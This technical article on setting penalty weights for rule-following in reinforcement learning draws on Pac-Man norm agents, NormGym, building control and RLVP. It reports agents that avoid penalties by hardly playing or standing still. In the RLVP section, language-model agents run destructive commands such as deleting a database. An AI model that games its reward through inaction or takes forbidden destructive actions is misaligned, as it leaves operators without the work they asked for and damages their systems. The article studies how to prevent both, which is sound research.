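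Because Neufeld and colleagues had recorded the score and the violations of each norm separately, they could work out which trial would have ranked first at each value of b without training again. As b rose, the penalties from the top-ranked trial reduced missed deadlines only slightly, but Pac-Man ate many more forbidden ghosts and scored more points by doing so. They therefore prefer a small b, which is also their answer to the problem of the car that never leaves the garage under strict ranking.

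### What the search found

For the vegan norm, the search settled on a charge of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points that a ghost is worth. The best of 100 trials is partly lucky, so Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents with the chosen charge and let each play 10,000 games:

| Norm | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 84.2% | 1,490 |
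| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |

With DQN, the norm lowers the score by 621 points per game, although the ghosts that Pac-Man no longer eats were worth about 740. The agent makes up the difference by winning more often when it isn't chasing ghosts. Dividing 621 points by the 3.70 ghosts gives a break-even weight of about 168 per ghost, without discounting. The penalty from the search is almost ten times as large.

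The gap has two likely causes. The first is that violations and score both fell and then levelled off as the charge rose in the search. All charges on that plateau give similar agents, so the exact figure of 1,637 means little. The second is that ghosts wander into Pac-Man by chance after it has eaten a power pellet. At a charge of 1,637, a 1% risk of eating a ghost lowers the expected reward by about 14 points. A detour of up to 14 steps to avoid that risk is therefore worthwhile, whereas at a charge of 201 not even a one-step detour is.

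The plateau agrees with the theory that no penalty is too large when there is only one prohibition. A second run of the merchant game also agrees with it. In that run, Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties for an agent that stores its values in a table. The search found different penalties than the linear program did, but the agent learned the same policy.

Agents that saw only images of the screen and the automaton states also learned the vegan norm, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game and winning 88% of their games. With the hungry norm alone, agents won 65% of their games on average and 86% in the best trial. Training from images with both norms produced no good agents. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between passing up a ghost and reaching 100 points, when the penalty is applied.

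The search does not always select the best charges. For the hungry and vegetarian norms, Neufeld and colleagues also tested an alternative pair of charges. With DQN, the alternative pair cut missed deadlines from 17% of games to 8%, and forbidden ghosts eaten from 0.21 per game to 0.05. By their own formula at b = 10, the alternative pair scores 102.6 and the winning pair 92.4. Five agents per trial are probably too few to rank charges reliably when training results vary this much.

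### The agent that kept both norms by hardly playing

The vegan and hungry norms can't both be kept by an agent that plays normally. The best it can do is eat exactly one ghost early on. The search used PPO, and Neufeld and colleagues then trained DQN agents with the same charges:

| Algorithm | Deadline missed | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.6% of games | 1.03 | 81.7% | 909 |
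| DQN | 40.6% of games | 0.09 | 18.1% | 44 |

The DQN agents commit fewer violations in total, 0.50 per game against 1.07, but only because they score almost nothing in at least half of their games. Any game in which Pac-Man reaches 100 points contains a violation, because having eaten a ghost by then breaks the vegan norm and not having eaten one breaks the hungry norm. With an average of 0.50 violations per game, at least half of the DQN agents' games must have had no violation and therefore ended below 100 points.

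DQN may have failed to learn, or it may have found a policy that really is better under the summed reward. Let v be the charge for eating a ghost and h the charge for missing the deadline. Without discounting, the two kinds of agent are worth

PPO: 909 − 1.03·v − 0.04·h

DQN: 44 − 0.09·v − 0.41·h

PPO's behaviour has a higher return than hardly playing if v is below about 921 + 0.39·h. If v were 1,637, as for the vegan norm alone, h would have to be above about 1,820. Discounting makes the condition stricter, because Pac-Man has to eat the ghost early and earns most of its points later. If the charges don't meet the condition, hardly playing is the better policy, and PPO produced the intended behaviour only because it didn't optimise fully.

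When Neufeld and colleagues added the penalty norm and searched for charges again, DQN won 77% of its games and ate 0.86 ghosts per game. The new charges probably account for much of the improvement, since an extra duty can't make the game easier. They also observed during the search that a very high charge for eating ghosts could increase violations of the hungry norm, and that high charges on either norm lowered the score.

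### Penalties that stop an agent from working

The agents in *NormGym* withdrew from their task in a similar way. The researchers trained a separate DQN for each of 50 norms, for a million steps each, in a simulated café with other agents. Besides training with and without the penalties of 20 for a violation and 5 for a collision, they tried keeping both penalties and adding a reward of 6 for every step towards the goal, with a loss of 6 for every step away from it. These are the results on new episodes in the same café, for a network with fully connected layers and one that also processes the map with convolutions, as image networks do:

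| Network | Training reward | Task success | Task completed within the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No penalties | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully connected | Penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Fully connected | Penalties and progress reward | 39.0% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | No penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Convolutional | Penalties and progress reward | 54.7% | 7.3% |

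The penalty of 20 is large enough in theory. An agent earns 10 for each of two goals and loses 0.1 per step, and the researchers argue that the penalty for a violation exceeds anything the agent could gain by saving steps in a 100-step episode. The argument also holds with the discount factor of 0.99 that they used in training, because reaching both goals immediately instead of 100 steps later would gain at most about 19.

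But this compares a violating route with a compliant route that the agent still has to discover. Without discounting, an agent that hasn't learned the norm and breaks it once while completing a 25-step task earns 20 for the task, minus 20 for the violation and 2.5 for the steps, or −2.5. If it breaks the norm twice, it earns −22.5, which is worse than the −20 for standing still through a 200-step training episode. In the test episodes, the trained agents waited on 55% of steps, and about one episode in five consisted only of waiting. The progress reward got them moving again but didn't make them consistently more compliant.

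This is weak evidence about how large a bolt's penalty should be. The comparison removes the norm penalty and the collision penalty together, and even the penalized agents collided with someone in about 64% of test episodes, so the collision penalty could explain part of the waiting. No run used a norm penalty between 0 and 20, so the results don't show whether a smaller one would have worked better.

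The agents also lacked an automaton's state, which a restraining bolt would supply. One norm forbids moving on three consecutive turns. An automaton for it would count consecutive moves, but the only past move in the network's input is the last one. Another norm allows an agent to sit only after visiting a marked zone, and the network has no record of past visits. The penalized agents did best on norms about which places they may enter, completing 33% and 44% of those tasks within the norm. They completed no tasks within the norm when it concerned timing and procedure or queueing. Missing memory may explain some of these failures, though queueing depends on the positions of other agents, which the network's input includes.

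### Why a large charge can harm training

In a finite environment, every penalty above C̄ gives the same optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues' theorem for physical systems sets no upper limit on the penalty. Neither result covers the process of finding an optimal policy.

Exploration is one source of trouble. Suppose that during training, the delivery robot's random moves take it into the zone at step 3 on 5% of its runs along the legal route. At G = 10 and γ = 0.9, the route is then worth 3.87 − 0.0405·C. Once C exceeds about 96, the robot does better by staying at its dock, which is worth 0. The sufficient weight of 123 that the designer calculated from the range of the rewards is above this limit. PPO evaluates a policy on runs that include these accidents, so it would train the robot to stay. Exploration and the accidents it causes usually fade as training goes on, but by then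 the robot may never leave the dock, so it can't discover that the route has become safe.

A large charge also makes it harder for a neural network to distinguish options by their task reward. At C = 1,000, the values of the robot's options run from about −804 for the shortcut to 3.87 for the legal route. A network whose estimates are off by 1% of that range can't tell delivering the parcel from staying at the dock. *CSPO* warns that large penalty coefficients can lead to overly conservative behaviour and increase the variance of the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the network.

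*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) reports a direct comparison. Its agents had to collect data and then move to their final positions in as few steps as possible. All of them trained with PPO, over 30 runs for each kind of reward:

| Reward | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Large penalty for an unsuccessful run | 105.8 |
| No penalty for missing the final positions | 27.8 |
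| Penalty with a weight that training adjusts | 18.1 |

The large penalty was meant to make agents finish the job, but it made them almost four times slower than agents without it. The gap is far larger than the variation between runs, though the comparison covers only one task.

The same problem arises in agents built on language models. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained such agents with an algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. Early in training, all the attempts often fail and receive the same task reward, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained with a penalty and no task reward, task success fell to zero in every run.

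Li and Shi's remedy keeps the task reward as the main incentive, penalizes specific forbidden actions, and gives the agent a credit when it meets a pending duty. Because the credit requires a duty to fulfil, the agent shouldn't be able to collect it by waiting, as it can when every legal step is rewarded. They also show the agent a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, since a credit can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries.

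They tested the penalty on command-line tasks where the forbidden actions were destructive commands, such as deleting a database. With the penalty, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task, and productive commands rose from 4 to about 13 per task. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The small model they used rarely solved the tasks, so the result is little evidence of how much a penalty would lower a more capable agent's success rate.

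Some researchers set the weight by how much it lowers task performance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000. It set the upper limit at the largest weight up to which the average return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. In CarGoal, a simulated driving task, even 0.3 failed this test, so the paper used it as the closest available weight. This method limits the loss of task performance but doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys the rule. If obeying the rule lowers the return by more than a quarter, no weight large enough to enforce it can pass the test. A drop in return alone also doesn't make clear whether obeying the rule inherently lowers the return or the penalty has disrupted the training.

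### A sufficient charge that was too weak to learn from

A penalty can also be large enough in theory but too small for training. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) studied heating and cooling in simulated buildings. The controller's score adds energy cost and carbon emissions, each weighted 0.2, to a measure of discomfort weighted 0.6. From runs at different weights, they estimated that accepting one more unit of discomfort reduces the weighted sum of energy cost and carbon by only about 0.15. This reduction, which economists call a shadow price, corresponds to the break-even weight, and the weight of 0.6 is about four times as large.

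The theory held for an optimiser that plans each step from a model of the building. The optimiser had its own penalty w for leaving the comfortable temperature range. On the 30 training scenarios, penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 gave scores within 0.2% of the score with a hard constraint. At 3,000 the score was 7.5% worse, and at 1,000 the optimiser did almost nothing to keep the temperature in range.

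The best of these weights didn't carry over to other buildings. On 48 new buildings, the penalty of 10,000 was 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on average, and 11.6% worse in the building with Phoenix's climate. The shadow price differs between buildings and climates, so a weight tuned on a few buildings can be too small for another. The Pac-Man penalties may not carry over either, since Neufeld and colleagues found them in one maze.

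Chen and colleagues then trained PPO agents on the building's score, with the discomfort weight fixed at 0.6. After three million steps, these agents still had not learned to keep the rooms comfortable. Since the penalty was large enough, Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too faint. All the rooms in a building share one reward per step, which dilutes the effect of any single uncomfortable room. Agents did much better when the weight kept rising during training for as long as discomfort stayed above a limit. In the two longest runs, the weight ended at 50 and 61 times its starting value.

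A larger weight helped here, whereas a large penalty did harm in the data-harvesting task. But the two experiments differ in more than the size of the weight. The building agents started with a small weight that grew as they learned, so they could learn the task before discomfort was heavily penalized. A designer whose agent retreats from its task could also try starting with a small weight and increasing it during training.

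### Telling a weak charge from failed training

The earlier test for a misbehaving agent, comparing its average summed reward with that of a compliant policy, must use the same charges, the same discount factor and the same time limit for both. Besides a handwritten route, the compliant policy might be a planner or an agent with a filter that blocks forbidden actions. The outcome depends on how the trained agent misbehaves:

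| Trained agent | Compliant policy earns more | Compliant policy earns less |
|---|---|---|
| Does its task but breaks the rule | Training failed, because the agent hasn't learned what the charge is for | The charge is probably too small |
| Keeps the rule but neglects its task | Training failed, because the agent stopped trying the task | Doing the task legally earns less than inaction, so check the step costs and the risk of accidents |

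In *NormGym*, a compliant agent that needed all 100 steps to reach both goals would earn 20 − 10 = 10 without discounting. At the end of training, the average return per episode was −25.4 for the fully connected network and −20.8 for the convolutional one, close to the −20 that an agent would earn by standing still, so training failed. A planner that knew the norm completed every test episode without a violation, so this is possible, but the planner had information that the networks lacked. To show that the agent could have learned better, the designer needs a compliant policy that uses only what the agent can observe.

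The choice of compliant policy matters, as the buildings show. Chen and colleagues trained a third kind of PPO agent whose actions pass through a filter that replaces any action predicted to cause discomfort with the nearest acceptable one. The average losses per step, in thousandths, were:

| Agent | After 1.2 million steps | After 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 48.7 | 47.1 |
| Filtered actions | 40.0 | 57.2 |
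| Weight adjusted in training | 37.8 | 28.0 |

After 1.2 million steps, the filtered agent has a lower (better) loss than the fixed-weight agent, which correctly points to failed training. After three million steps, the filtered agent's loss is higher, because its energy use had got worse for reasons that Chen and colleagues couldn't identify. A designer who ran the test then would wrongly conclude that the weight was too small. The planner with a hard constraint gives a clearer result, with a loss of 0.012 on the competition's hidden test buildings against 0.059 for the fixed-weight agent. The designer should therefore compare against the best compliant policy available. If that policy has the higher loss, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the weight is too small.

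### Two logs instead of one

The summed reward, or return, can be misleading on its own. The return of the *NormGym* agents rose during training from large negative values to about −20, but much of the rise may have come from agents that stopped moving and so stopped incurring penalties. The researchers warn that one can't tell from the return whether agents incurred fewer penalties or reached more goals.

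A designer who logs the task return and the discounted violation count separately can see the difference. The designer can also find a break-even weight without further training by dividing the agent's gain in task return over the compliant policy by its violation count. Chen and colleagues used the same separation to score their existing runs under different comfort weights, and found that a soft constraint beat the hard one when the comfort weight was below the shadow price.

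These calculations cover only the behaviour in the logs. Under the new penalty, the agent may switch to another violation, as the delivery robot did when it gave up the shortcut for the corner, so the designer has to train again and repeat the comparison.

### Raising the task reward on purpose

Another check is to train again with a larger task reward. For an optimal agent, multiplying the task reward by k has the same effect as dividing the charge by k, so the rerun tests the safety margin. The charge of 12.5 that keeps the delivery robot from cutting the corner at a fee of 10 is too small once the fee passes about 11.1. A rerun at a fee of 12 would reveal this, but repeated tests at a fee of 10 would not. If the operator might pay up to 20 for a delivery, the charge must exceed 22.4.

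The rerun also helps diagnose why an agent neglects its task. If the agent starts working within the rule when the task reward goes up, the old penalty was probably discouraging it from trying. If it starts working but breaks the rule, it probably never learned a compliant way to do the task. *NormGym*'s progress reward had roughly the second effect, though it changed the reward for individual steps and not the size of the goal rewards. With neural networks, doubling the task reward may produce a different agent than halving the penalty, because the size of the rewards affects how the network learns. A designer who wants to know how the agent will respond to a larger penalty should therefore raise the penalty itself instead of lowering the task reward.

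### How many test episodes a clean record needs

The remaining check compares the number of violations with the number of test episodes. If an agent breaks no rule in n independent episodes, the designer can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below about 3/n. For the delivery robot, suppose that cutting the corner saves two steps, as before, but leads into the zone at an unknown rate. A clean record leaves these possibilities open:

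| Test runs without a violation | Violation rate still possible | Charge needed if the corner has that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 374 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 1,870 |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% | 74,800 |

A robot trained with a charge of 12.5 could be cutting a corner that takes it into the zone on 3% of runs and still have about a 5% chance of avoiding the zone in all 100 test runs.

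The last two rows match the number of games in Neufeld and colleagues' search trials and in their final tests. Those games are not independent evidence about the next agent, because five agents played the 5,000 and twenty played the 200,000. If one training run in ten goes wrong, five agents will all turn out well 59% of the time, however many games each plays. A designer who plans to retrain the agent, on another warehouse floor or after an update, therefore has to test several training runs and look at the worst agent as well as the average.
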